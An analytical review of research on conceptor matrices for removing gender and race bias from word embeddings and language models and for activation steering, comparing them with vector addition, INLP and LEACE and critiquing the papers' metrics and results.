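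Karve and colleagues' results are mixed, although they conclude that conceptors outperform hard methods. They compared the two approaches on three collections, with four versions of the word list for each. The conceptor brought the score closer to zero than Bolukbasi's method in all 12 cases for careers and families, but in only 6 for mathematics and arts and 3 for science and arts. In a similar test for race, which used European American and African American names and pleasant and unpleasant words, the conceptor lowered the score in GloVe from 1.35 to 0.69.

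The edit did little harm to the vectors' general quality. With GloVe, scores rose on five of seven word-similarity tests and fell from 76.03 to 70.92 on one of the others. This fits the earlier results on word frequency, because gendered words share the strong directions that all common words have, and damping those directions tends to help.

### BERT and GPT models

BERT and the GPT models give the same word a different vector in each context. Karve and colleagues' method worked erratically on BERT. For science and arts, for example, it changed the effect size from −0.91 to 0.97. In *Conceptor-Aided Debiasing of Large Language Models*, Yifei and colleagues attribute this to the choice of word lists. They fixed errors in the code, removed outlying words from the lists and took the vectors from sentences in the Brown Corpus, an old collection of American texts in many genres.

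They applied conceptors in two ways. Post-processing leaves the trained model unchanged and multiplies its output vectors by I − C. Conceptor-intervened BERT (CI-BERT) inserts such a matrix after every layer and then continues training the whole network for one pass through Wikipedia. They measured bias with SEAT, a version of WEAT that puts the words into simple sentences, and reported the mean absolute effect size over six gender tests. GLUE is a set of nine language-understanding tasks. The table also includes scores from an earlier survey for two hard methods, SentenceDebias, which deletes a bias direction, and iterative null-space projection (INLP), which deletes many directions one after another.

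| Model | SEAT (lower is better) | GLUE (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.620 | 77.74 |
| With conceptor post-processing | 0.311 | 79.51 |
| CI-BERT, after further training | 0.280 | 76.71 |
| With INLP | 0.204 | 76.76 |
| With SentenceDebias | 0.434 | 77.81 |

INLP reduced the SEAT score most, so the paper's claim of state-of-the-art debiasing holds only if task performance also counts. The conceptor score of 0.311 is also the best result from many settings that Yifei and colleagues tried on SEAT itself. The same method scored 0.358 without outlier removal and 0.523 with sentences from Reddit instead of the Brown Corpus.

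The GLUE scores are weak evidence that the edit preserves information. Each model trains for three passes on the GLUE tasks before the test, so it could compensate for the edit. A gain of 1.77 points could also partly reflect random differences between training runs.

Building conceptors into the network improved little on post-processing, and most of its benefit came from the conceptor matrices. With the matrices and the original weights, the SEAT score was 0.336. With the newly trained weights and no matrices, it was 0.592, almost as high as before. During training, the bias first fell below the post-processing level and then rose again, perhaps because the model relearned it.

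Post-processing did less well on WinoBias, a more practical test in which a model must work out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to. One reading fits a stereotype about occupations and the other goes against it. Post-processing reduced the performance gap between male and female pronouns from 38.3 to 22.3 points, but it increased the gap between sentences that fit the stereotype and those that oppose it from 11.2 to 27.0. Yifei and colleagues regard this as an acceptable trade-off between two kinds of bias, but it also means that BERT relied on stereotypes more than twice as heavily after the edit, even though its SEAT score had halved. CI-BERT reduced both gaps, to 17.0 and 4.1 points.

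To address bias against combinations of groups, such as African American women, they combined a gender and a race conceptor with AND. This lowered the average score on five tests of combined bias from 0.673 to 0.434, compared with 0.613 for the gender conceptor alone and 0.635 for the race conceptor. (The paper prints the same five test scores for both single conceptors but different averages, so one row must be wrong.) The combined conceptor hardly changed the separate gender and race scores. This is expected because AND keeps only the directions that both conceptors use, so removing both biases in full requires OR.

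All these models are now old. The largest, GPT-J, dates from 2021 and has six billion parameters. Post-processing reduced its SEAT score only from 0.940 to 0.833, though without tuning.

### What a linear classifier can recover

WEAT and SEAT measure cosines between vectors. A stricter question is whether a classifier can still work out the gender from the edited vectors. After soft removal, it can. Since I − C = (I + α²R)⁻¹, its inverse is I + α²R, and a linear classifier with weights w on the original vectors has an exact equivalent on the edited ones:

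wᵀx = [(I + α²R)w]ᵀ(I − C)x.

If the edit divides the gender component by 17, the classifier can multiply the corresponding weight by 17 and make the same predictions as before. Noise, rounding or a penalty on large weights can make this harder, but the method itself doesn't prevent it. The layers of a network can compensate in the same way, which may be how CI-BERT relearned its bias.

The main advantage of hard removal is that it can hide an attribute from linear classifiers. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) note in *Null It Out* that an invertible transformation can never do this. They introduced INLP, which trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects the vectors onto the null space of its weights and repeats the process until new classifiers do little better than chance. For a two-valued attribute, each round deletes one more direction, along with any other information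 it contains.

*LEACE* (2023) achieves the same aim with a single formula and the smallest possible change to the vectors. Let z be the attribute, μ the mean of x, Σ the covariance matrix of x (assumed invertible) and c the covariance between x and z. For an attribute with two values, the edited vector is

x − c · cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c).

The edited vectors have zero covariance with z, so both groups have the same mean. No linear classifier can then predict z better on these data than one that ignores the vectors. Fitting the formula requires labels for z, but applying it to new data does not.

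A conceptor uses no such labels. Its matrix R pools the male and female words without subtracting their mean, so it describes what the words have in common as well as what separates them. Suppose male words lie at (1, 0.5) and female words at (1, −0.5). The energies along the two axes are 1 and 0.25. With α = 1, I − C keeps 50 per cent of the common component and 80 per cent of the gender component, so gender becomes stronger relative to the common component. LEACE would move both groups to (1, 0).

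The two kinds of measurement can also disagree for hard methods. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection that removes the difference between the male and female means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and it disturbed the neighbours of other words less. But INLP gave better WEAT scores, so a WEAT score can keep improving after linear classifiers can no longer detect the attribute.

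### What survives hard removal

Protection against linear classifiers does not stop other kinds of classifier. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined word vectors after two earlier debiasing methods, neither based on conceptors. They could still recover gender from the distances between supposedly neutral words. Karve and colleagues cite this result as a reason to test debiasing on practical tasks as well as with WEAT. Neither they nor Yifei and colleagues report training a classifier to recover gender after conceptor removal.

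LEACE has a similar limit, because two groups with equal means can still differ in spread. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applied LEACE to layer 9 of DINOv2, an image model, to remove information about a picture's background. AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, fell to 0.59 for a newly trained linear classifier but stayed above 0.98 for a non-linear one. Two layers later, linear classifiers could detect the background again, since a network's non-linear units can turn a difference in spread back into a difference in means.

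Opposite covariances within parts of a data set can also cancel out, giving zero covariance over the whole set. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that attributes remained predictable within groups after LEACE in every encoder it tested.

Recent methods therefore aim to hide concepts from non-linear classifiers too. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removed gender from representations of short biographies and then tested the result with three other types of classifier. These classifiers identified gender correctly at most 3.1 percentage points more often than always guessing the more common gender would, while 73 to 75 per cent of professions could still be predicted. Stronger removal usually loses more information. For example, the projection in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) hides an attribute better when it keeps fewer dimensions.

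Researchers have largely stopped using conceptors for debiasing. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) tests models including Llama 2 and lists fourteen rival methods. These include INLP and SentenceDebias, but none uses conceptors. No one appears to have published a test of conceptor debiasing on a current language model in 2025 or 2026.

The closest recent evidence is about whether removing one concept damages others. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) computed conceptors for sentiment, political leaning and depression in two Gemma 2 models and one Qwen 2.5 model. It reports that the negated sentiment conceptor preserved at least 80 per cent of the structure of the other two concepts. This geometric measurement does not show how much sentiment a classifier could still detect.

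A second paper from the same group, *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026), takes a conceptor computed from centred data pooled across both sides of a contrast and splits it into three parts: an average filter for the two sides, a part from the difference between their means, and a part from the difference in their spread. In experiments on five language models, the second and third parts both helped to reconstruct contrasts in new data. LEACE equalises only the means, so a conceptor can damp differences that LEACE leaves untouched, without removing them entirely.

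## How does a conceptor steer a language model?

Activation steering changes a language model's hidden activations while it runs, without changing its weights. It is usually used to bring out a behaviour, whereas the edits in the previous section mostly remove something from finished representations.

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In GPT-J, the stream has 4,096 numbers per token and passes through 28 layers.

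Additive steering replaces an activation h in the stream with h + βv, where v is a fixed vector and β sets the strength. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) defines v as the mean activation on examples of a concept minus the mean on examples without it. For a task such as finding antonyms, v can simply be the mean activation on prompts that demonstrate the task.

Joris Postmus and Steven Abreu replaced the vector with a conceptor in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, a paper for a NeurIPS workshop in 2024. Their procedure has three steps:

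1. Run the model on prompts that demonstrate the behaviour, and record the last token's activation at one layer.
2. Compute the correlation matrix R of these activations and the conceptor C.
3. On a new prompt, replace the activation h at that layer by βCh, and let the later layers continue as usual.

### Moving an activation or rescaling it

Suppose a conceptor in two dimensions has s = 0.9 along the first axis and s = 0.2 along the second. With β = 2, it multiplies the first component of every activation by 1.8 and the second by 0.4. The table compares this with adding the vector (3, 0).

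| Activation h | After addition | After the conceptor |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (5, 3) | (3.6, 1.2) |
| (0, 3) | (3, 3) | (0, 1.2) |
| (−2, 3) | (1, 3) | (−3.6, 1.2) |

Addition moves all three activations by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. The conceptor's effect depends on each activation's existing values. It multiplies the component along the first axis by 1.8, which moves the first and third activations further apart along that axis and leaves the second activation's component at zero.

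The third row shows a limit that holds for every aperture and every positive β. C is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so steering can amplify or damp an activation's component along one of C's principal directions but cannot reverse its sign. Because hᵀCh is never negative, the steered activation is also never more than 90 degrees from the original. Additive steering can turn an activation in any direction if β is large enough.

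Other linear maps can reverse a sign. For a vector v of length 1, Gaintseva and colleagues use the reflection

h − 2(vᵀh)v,

which flips the component along v and leaves everything else unchanged. A soft version is I − 2C, which reverses every principal direction with s above ½, but this matrix has negative eigenvalues and so is no longer a conceptor.

A conceptor can only rescale what an activation already has along a direction. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues overlook this limit when they conclude that a conceptor can achieve any effect that additive steering can. They compute one conceptor from both sides of a contrast, such as positive and negative sentences. For sentiment in the Gemma models, its ten strongest directions contained at least 95 per cent of the difference between the two means. But a conceptor that treats both sides alike has no built-in preference for either, even if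 it contains the difference between them. This fits one of their results on political questions, where Gemma-2 2B already gave left-leaning answers an average probability of 0.64 and the conceptor raised it to 0.80.

### How rescaling can still bring out a new behaviour

A conceptor can't supply a missing component along one of its principal directions, but it can along other directions, which is why it can make a model perform a task that the prompt doesn't mention. Suppose a conceptor C passes the direction (1, 1) in full and blocks (1, −1). It then turns (2, 0) into (1, 1), adding a second component, and also turns (3, −1) into (1, 1), reversing the sign of the second component.

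Something similar can happen in a language model, because its activations are not spread evenly around the origin. They share a large common offset, and R includes it because the formula doesn't subtract the mean. If m is the mean activation on the task prompts and S is the covariance around it, then R = mmᵀ + S. For small apertures C is close to α²R, which gives

βCh ≈ βα²[(mᵀh)m + Sh].

The first term is a multiple of m, the same vector that additive steering uses for such a task. Its size depends on h's component along m, which is usually positive because of the common offset. So even if h contains nothing specific to antonyms, the offset it contains can be enough for the conceptor to add the rest of m.

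The offset also affects what the sign of a component means. If positive sentences have a component of 8 along some direction and negative ones have 6, both are positive numbers, and rescaling moves both the same way. Postmus and Abreu therefore also tested mean-centring, which Jorgensen and colleagues had introduced for additive steering. It subtracts a general mean μ, computed from ordinary text, before the conceptor acts and adds it back afterwards:

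h′ = βC(h − μ) + μ.

C now comes from the centred activations. The conceptor rescales only the deviations from the common offset μ and leaves the offset unchanged. In the example, μ = 7, so the two components become +1 and −1, and the conceptor can move them apart.

Replacing μ with the task mean m would pull the activation towards its typical task value along every blocked direction, so this version can add what an activation lacks. Such a map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, is called affine. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that Postmus and Abreu extended their method to affine steering in 2025.

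*A conceptor by any other name*, a forum post from 2026, proposes replacing the part of h that C passes with the same part of d, the activation of a "donor" text, such as one in a pirate's voice, and keeping the rest of h. The new activation is h + C(d − h). The post reports no experiment.

### What replacement throws away

Adding a steering vector to h keeps all the information in h, at least until a later layer processes the result. Replacing h with βCh keeps only the part of h that lies in directions spanned by the example prompts' activations. With 100 prompts there are at most 100 such directions, so in GPT-J replacement removes at least 3,996 of the 4,096 dimensions, whatever the aperture. With a single example x, the steered activation is always a multiple of x, and only the size and sign of that multiple depend on the new prompt.

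The example prompts therefore have to vary in every way that steering should preserve. A conceptor for antonyms needs examples with many different words, so that the directions that distinguish "hot" from "tall" have energy in R. If steering changes only the activation at the last token, later layers can also retrieve the word from earlier tokens.

The filter is not always soft within the directions it keeps. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used 200 sentences per concept. At an aperture of 10, the singular values of their sentiment conceptor for Gemma-2 2B added up to an average of 196.4 across layers, out of a possible 200. Replacing an activation with the output of such a conceptor is close to a hard projection onto the space spanned by the 200 sentences.

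A gentler rule blends the conceptor with the identity matrix:

h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh, with β between 0 and 1.

With blending, the activation keeps a fraction 1 − β of its component along a direction that C blocks, instead of losing it entirely. In Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' tests on open-ended text, replacement had stronger effects than blending but produced degenerate output in 38 per cent of configurations, compared with 13 per cent for blending.

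Miao and colleagues use the same blend to steer robot-control models, and warn that a conceptor at full strength can be too aggressive. This may be partly because they subtract the mean when computing C but, as they describe the method, apply C to the whole activation. At β = 1, this would remove most of the mean in directions where the activations vary little.

### Why β matters although the model normalises

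In the replacement rule, β can be greater than 1. Each layer of a transformer normalises its input to a standard size before using it, so the next layer uses the same vector whether the stream contains Ch or 4Ch. At first sight, then, a β above 1 should make no difference.

But GPT-J normalises only the copy that a layer reads. The stream itself carries on at its old size, and the layer adds its update u to that. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) writes both stages of a transformer layer this way, with the result of each stage added to its own input. After steering, the next layer's output is therefore

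βCh + u,

where u doesn't depend on β. Suppose Ch has length 10 and u has length 20. With β = 1, the update is twice as long as the steered activation, while with β = 4 it is half as long. So β sets how much weight the steered activation has against everything the later layers add. If β is too small, the updates swamp the steering, and if it is too large, the later layers can hardly affect the answer.

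Postmus's bachelor's thesis at Groningen, also called *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, gives an idea of the sizes involved. A search over many settings chose α = 0.0125 and β = 3.9 for the conceptor without mean-centring. At that aperture, a direction needs an energy of 6,400 for s to reach one half. The combined factor βs exceeds 1 only if the energy is above

1/(α²(β − 1)),

which is about 2,200 here. The steering therefore amplifies directions stronger than this and damps all the others. For energies well below 6,400, βs is close to βα²σ, so a smaller aperture with a larger β has nearly the same effect. Mean-centring removes the large common offset, which is probably why the search chose a larger aperture, 0.05, for the centred version.

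### The first experiments

Postmus and Abreu tested the method on GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, using simple tasks such as mapping a word to its antonym or a country to its capital. Todd and colleagues had used such tasks to show that adding a vector to the stream can make a model perform a function without any examples in the prompt.

For the GPT-J experiments in his thesis, Postmus wrote 100 prompts per function, each with ten word pairs and the last answer missing, in the style of "old:young, vanish:appear, dark:". He recorded the activation at the final colon, where the model is about to answer, and computed the vector and the conceptor from these activations. Each test prompt gave one word and a colon, with no examples. An answer counted as correct if the model's most likely next token was the first token of the right answer. He ran 1,000 test prompts per function at each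 of eight layers and repeated everything with five random seeds.

In the workshop paper, Postmus and Abreu again used five seeds. They chose the best settings separately for each layer. On GPT-J, antonym accuracy was 20.5 per cent with addition, 31.2 per cent with mean-centred addition and 52.1 per cent with the conceptor. On the country-to-capital task, the figures were 32.0, 63.9 and 81.6 per cent.

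The thesis includes results for all six functions, using one set of settings that Postmus tuned only on antonyms. The table shows accuracy in per cent at layer 14, where performance was best overall. Both methods use mean-centring.

| Function | Addition | Conceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 24.3 | 46.1 |
| Country to capital | 57.4 | 79.4 |
| English to French | 5.6 | 48.0 |
| Present to past tense | 82.9 | 91.2 |
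| Singular to plural | 87.1 | 95.1 |
| Capitalise | 94.6 | 95.5 |

The standard deviation across seeds was below 1.5 points in every case, so chance can't explain the large gaps. The conceptor's lead was smallest where addition already worked well. At the earliest layers tested, where every method did poorly, addition was slightly ahead.

Tuning is a more serious concern. The French score of 5.6 per cent may be low only because a strength chosen for antonyms was wrong for translation. The conceptor also has two settings to tune, α and β, while addition has one. But when Postmus and Abreu tuned each layer separately, the conceptor still led mean-centred addition by about 21 points on antonyms and 18 on capitals, compared with 22 on each in the thesis. Poor tuning of addition is unlikely to explain most of the difference on these two tasks.

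The thesis compares the conceptor with an additive vector made by averaging the whole residual stream, a method that Todd and colleagues used only as a baseline. Their main method builds the vector from the outputs of a few selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The conceptor's advantage over the baseline does not show that it would beat the main method.

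It is also unclear how far the results carry over to ordinary use. Both models are old, and each test checked a single token, so a model could score well even if it wrote nonsense afterwards. Postmus acknowledges in the thesis that the effects on grammar and on the model's other abilities are unknown. He did get readable sentences when he steered GPT-2 XL towards the themes of love and weddings, but he gives only a few examples, without scores. An abstract on the paper's NeurIPS page also claims better results in removing toxic language, but the full paper does not report that experiment.

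Another limit is that a conceptor needs many examples, whereas additive steering can work with a single pair of contrasting prompts. *Steering Clear* (Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2024) compared steering vectors with more flexible methods in a toy setting. The vectors usually did better when data were scarce, and the flexible methods did better on complex tasks if they had enough data. The paper includes no experiments on language models, so its results are only a reason to expect the conceptor's lead to shrink with fewer than 100 prompts.

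### Two functions at once

Postmus and Abreu also tried to make GPT-J perform two functions at once. They combined the two functions' conceptors with AND, which keeps the directions that both use. This worked better than averaging the two steering vectors, but mostly worse than steering built from examples of the combined task. AND is therefore most useful when such examples are hard to get.

AND may not be the right operation. Producing a capitalised plural presumably requires the directions for both plurals and capitals, and OR keeps both. In an earlier test in the thesis, Postmus used OR for this same task and got almost twice the accuracy of adding the two vectors.

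The numerical details may blur the distinction. The paper's formula for AND, (R₁⁻¹ + R₂⁻¹)⁻¹, uses inverses that don't exist when each matrix comes from 100 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, so the result depends on what the software does instead. If it uses pseudoinverses and the two sets of activations lie in perpendicular directions, the formula gives R₁ + R₂, which is the matrix for OR. The success of "AND" is hard to interpret without knowing how the code handled the missing inverses.

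### The cost of a matrix

A steering vector for GPT-J has 4,096 entries, and a conceptor has about 16.8 million. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the conceptor takes about 67 megabytes for each layer and behaviour. The time needed to compute a conceptor grows with the cube of the model's width, but this still takes much less computation than retraining a model. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues needed about 30 seconds per concept on Gemma-2 9B.

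With few examples, most of this cost is avoidable. If the N recorded activations are the rows of a matrix X, the conceptor is also equal to

C = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + Nα⁻²I)⁻¹X.

The matrix to invert is now only N × N. For 100 prompts, the conceptor can be stored as 100 scaled directions, which takes about 1.6 megabytes, and applied with about 0.8 million multiplications per token. Applying the full matrix takes 16.8 million multiplications per token, roughly 0.3 per cent of the computation GPT-J already does for each token.

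Steering can also add no computation at run time. If the next operation multiplies the steered activation βCh by a weight matrix W, then W(βCh) = (βWC)h, so one can compute βWC in advance and use it in place of W. This replacement is not exact in the residual stream, because the activation is normalised before it reaches the next weights and the stream also carries it past them to later layers. The conceptor can, however, be multiplied exactly into the weights that produce an attention block's output. Gaintseva and colleagues point out that their maps can be built into the weights in this way. Steering then applies to every token of every prompt until the old weights are restored.

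## Is conceptor steering better than adding a vector?

Early results on GPT-J favoured conceptors, but the tests scored only the next token. In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested whole answers from newer models. They steered the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2 on three concepts: sentiment (positive or negative), political leaning (left or right) and depression (depressive or healthy language). They also analysed the activations of Qwen-2.5 3B, but did not steer it. They conclude that conceptors match or beat added vectors and break the model's output much less often.

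### One conceptor for two opposite poles

Each concept has two poles, and each of the 100 training pairs has one sentence from each pole. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues computed a single conceptor from all 200 activations at a layer. In *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, each conceptor came from examples of one target behaviour.

Pooling changes R in a simple way. If the two poles have the means m + d and m − d, and S is the average covariance within a pole, then

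R = mmᵀ + ddᵀ + S.

The difference between the poles adds an energy of ‖d‖² along d, so the pooled conceptor passes d unless that difference is small. With one pole, d appears only as part of that pole's mean. This fits the measurements for sentiment in the Gemma models, where the ten strongest directions from either pole alone contained only about 10 per cent of the difference between the means, compared with at least 95 per cent when the poles were pooled. The gap was smaller for political leaning and in Qwen. Even when a conceptor passes d, it only rescales each activation's existing component along d, whereas an added vector shifts every activation by the same amount.

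The study used both rules from the previous section: replacement, with β between 1 and 10, and blending with the identity, which the paper calls interpolation, with β between 0.4 and 0.8. Under interpolation, a direction with singular value s keeps the fraction

1 − β(1 − s),

which is never more than 1. Interpolation therefore can't enlarge the concept's component. It can only shrink the other components, so its effect depends on which ones it shrinks.

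Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues used an aperture of 10 for most of their analysis. At that aperture, the Gemma models' conceptors are nearly hard and let through almost every direction in which the 200 sentences differ, including differences of topic, grammar and style. With β = 0.6, interpolation leaves the activation unchanged along those directions and shrinks it to 40 per cent along all others. The search for good steering settings included apertures as small as 0.001, but one test with reported settings used an aperture of 5 and β = 0.6, which is close to this case. The paper does not include a control conceptor computed from 200 sentences unrelated to the concept, which would show how much of the effect comes from the concept itself.

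### Results on 500 prompts

The main score is the win ratio, the share of prompts on which a classifier rates the steered answer higher on the target concept than the unsteered one. If steering changed the answers at random, the win ratio would be about 0.5. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues chose settings on 50 prompts and tested on 500 new ones. They compared the conceptor with two added vectors: the mean activation over all 200 sentences, and that mean minus the mean over random sentences.

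| Model and concept | Conceptor | Mean activation | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, sentiment | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2 2B, political leaning | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2 2B, depression | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2 9B, sentiment | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Gemma-2 9B, political leaning | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-2 9B, depression | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

With 500 prompts, the standard error is about 0.02 for each win ratio and about 0.03 for the difference between two of them. The conceptor leads the better vector by 0.12 and 0.11 on sentiment, and by 0.09 on political leaning in the 9B model. These leads are too large to be chance. Its other three leads are between 0.02 and 0.04 and could easily be chance. On political leaning in the 2B model, even the conceptor's score is hard to distinguish from no effect.

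The best settings on the 2B model scored 0.82 for sentiment and 0.74 for political leaning on the 50 prompts, compared with 0.68 and 0.53 on the new prompts. Much of this drop is to be expected from choosing the best of many settings on a small test. At each layer, the search covered 63 combinations of α and β for the conceptor and four strengths for each vector. If every setting had a true win ratio of 0.5 and the results were independent, the best of 63 would still score about 0.67 on average on 50 prompts, and the best of four about 0.57.

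Real settings resemble one another, so the true bias is smaller. But it still inflates the paper's layer-by-layer comparison on the 2B model, where conceptors scored between 0.70 and 0.82 at most layers and the vectors scored about 0.50 to 0.62. The table above avoids this bias because it uses new prompts, although the conceptor was still tuned with a finer search.

### What the win ratio rewards

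Half of the prompts lean towards one pole and half towards the other. An appendix gives separate sentiment scores for the two halves, which imply that a win on a negative prompt means a more negative answer. The win ratio therefore rises when steering strengthens whichever pole the prompt already suggests. A vector that made every answer more positive would win on all the positive prompts, lose on all the negative ones, and score 0.5, however well it worked.

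A conceptor suits this measure because it rescales existing differences. The two added vectors don't rescale them, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues deliberately built these vectors without a preferred pole. They argue that the goal is to steer towards the concept in general, and that a vector from one pole to the other would be unfair to half of the prompts. But people who steer a model usually want one particular pole. The appendix also tests ordinary difference vectors on the 2B model, one from negative to positive and one from positive to negative.

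| Method | Positive prompts: answer more positive | Negative prompts: answer more negative |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptor | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Vector towards positive | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Vector towards negative | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Suppose we want positive answers to all prompts. The vector towards positive succeeded on 64 per cent of the positive prompts and, if there were no ties, on 84 per cent of the negative ones, an average of 74 per cent. The conceptor's figures would be 76 and 52 per cent, an average of 64 per cent. If we instead want to strengthen each prompt's own pole, positive or negative, and we know which it is, we can pick the matching vector each time. The success rates are then 64 per cent on positive prompts and 72 per cent on negative ones, an average of 68 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the conceptor.

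These scores appear to come from the 50-prompt set, so the differences could be chance. Even so, the study provides no evidence that conceptors beat an ordinary steering vector at pushing text towards a chosen pole. The conceptor's advantage is that it can strengthen either pole without anyone specifying which one the prompt has.

The same thing happened on a multiple-choice test of political leaning. The unsteered 2B model chose the left-leaning option on 70 per cent of questions, the right-leaning one on 22 per cent and a neutral one on 8 per cent. With the conceptor it chose left on 84 per cent and never chose neutral, which leaves 16 per cent for the right. When each question began with the sentence "You are a republican", the unsteered model chose left on 50 per cent and right on 44 per cent, and the conceptor raised these to 54 and 46. In both cases steering removed the neutral answers,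 but the user could not control which side gained.

### Degenerate and misleading answers

Strong steering can make a model repeat itself until it reaches the length limit. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call a setting degenerate if its answers average more than twice the length of the unsteered ones.

| Steering rule | Degenerate settings |
|---|---|
| Conceptor, interpolation | 13% |
| Added mean difference | 30% |
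| Conceptor, replacement | 38% |
| Added mean activation | 58% |

The paper's introduction compares the gentler conceptor rule, interpolation, with the cruder vector (13 against 58 per cent). The other conceptor rule, replacement, failed more often than the mean difference, but it was more effective than interpolation at typical settings. On the 2B model, its median win ratios were 0.52 for sentiment and 0.50 for political leaning, compared with 0.40 and 0.38 for interpolation. The gap was smaller at the best settings, where interpolation reached 0.80 and 0.68 and replacement reached 0.82 and 0.74.

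The failure rates also depend on which strengths the researchers tried. For the vectors, β went up to 5. The mean activation includes the large offset that all activations share, so adding it five times probably moves an activation by several times its own length. The search would have produced fewer failures if it had been limited to weaker additions, and more if it had included stronger conceptors.

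A fairer comparison measures the damage each method does when all have the same effect. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) does this for other steering methods, on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It sets each method's strength so that all reach the same average concept score, then measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting ordinary text. A similar test that included conceptors would settle whether they do less damage than vectors.

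Measuring answer length misses other kinds of harm. In one of the paper's examples, when asked what it loves most about its family, the unsteered model answers that it is a language model and has no family, while the steered model describes a family that is always there for it. Another prompt is "I think the trial was rigged." The unsteered model lists the kinds of reasons someone might give, but the steered model asserts that witnesses were threatened and confessions coerced, though the prompt does not identify the trial. Both steered answers are fluent and of normal length, and the sentiment and political classifiers do not check facts.

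### Does the quota find the right layer?

To choose which layer to steer, researchers often train a classifier, called a probe, at every layer and pick the layer where the probe best separates the two poles. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues propose using the conceptor's quota instead, which requires no labels. They computed the quota at α = 10 for each layer and compared it with the AUROC of linear probes on six public data sets.

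On five of the data sets, the correlation between the quota and AUC across layers was between 0.71 and 0.96 in all three models. It was lower on the sixth, which covers clinical depression, where the probes did little better than chance at any layer. A simpler measure, the share of the energy in the ten strongest directions, correlated with AUC about as strongly as the quota did on the smaller Gemma model, but hardly at all on Qwen.

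These correlations don't establish that the quota measures the concept. The quota comes from the pooled activations, so shuffling the labels "positive" and "negative" would not change it. It also depends on the size of the activations. Doubling every activation at a layer would move a direction with energy 0.01 from s = 0.5 to s = 0.8 at this aperture, although a probe could separate the poles just as well as before. Activations in the residual stream tend to grow with depth as layers add their updates, and early layers tend to represent meaning less clearly. Both curves could therefore rise together for unrelated reasons.

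Activation size is probably not the whole explanation, because the quota for sentiment peaked in layers 3 to 10, well before the end of the network, and political leaning had its richer structure in layers 15 to 24. Rescaling each layer's activations to the same average length and computing the quota from sentences unrelated to the concept would help separate the explanations. The paper does neither, although it reports that the correlations hold for apertures from 2 to 50.

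The quota also has little room to vary on the Gemma models, where an average of 196 to 198 out of 200 directions are already open. Almost all the remaining variation comes from the weakest directions, with energies not far above 0.01. These are more likely to reflect details of individual sentences than the main contrast between the poles.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues nevertheless interpret small differences in the total as differences in the complexity of the concepts. In Qwen, for example, the totals were 188.7 for sentiment, 191.5 for political leaning and 193.8 for depression. But the depression sentences were written to cover the symptoms in a standard clinical questionnaire, so they may simply have been more varied.

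The highest correlation, 0.96, came from Reddit posts about depression, but it is the least useful in practice because the AUC was between 0.96 and 0.99 at every layer, so any layer would have worked. A better test is whether choosing layers by quota leads to good steering. Miao and colleagues tried this on robot-control models, using the quota to pick the layer and the overlap between two conceptors to narrow the range of apertures. They searched at most 8 per cent of the possible settings and recovered 93 per cent of the best setting's performance. Whatever the quota measures, it can therefore help to narrow a search.

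### Combining concepts with AND and NOT

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested the AND and NOT operations on the 2B model with two pairs of concepts: political leaning with sentiment, and abortion with LGBTQ rights. They measured the overlap within each pair by taking the ten strongest directions of each concept and averaging the squared cosines of the angles between the two ten-dimensional spaces. The overlap ranges from 0 for perpendicular spaces to 1 for identical ones.

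The overlap was about 0.19 for the first pair and 0.50 for the second. An appendix gives 0.28 and 0.53 for layer 15. The first pair's overlap may overstate what the two concepts share, because the activations still contain their common offset, and one shared direction out of ten is enough for an overlap of 0.1.

For each pair, the model answered 300 multiple-choice questions. One option expressed both concepts, two expressed one concept each, and the fourth was neutral. The table shows the average probability of the option that each operation should favour.

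| Operation | Favoured option | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political AND sentiment | Both | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Sentiment AND (NOT political) | Sentiment only | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Abortion AND LGBTQ rights | Both | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Abortion AND (NOT LGBTQ rights) | Abortion only | 0.20 | 0.27 |

All four changes are in the right direction. The last is the clearest, because the probability of the option about LGBTQ rights alone also fell, from 0.31 to 0.22, and the model chose the abortion option on 30 per cent of questions instead of 19. Adding NOT also helped with sentiment, where the plain sentiment conceptor had raised the probability only to 0.28. There the gain came mainly from the neutral option, whose probability fell from 0.20 to 0.12, while that of the political option stayed about the same.

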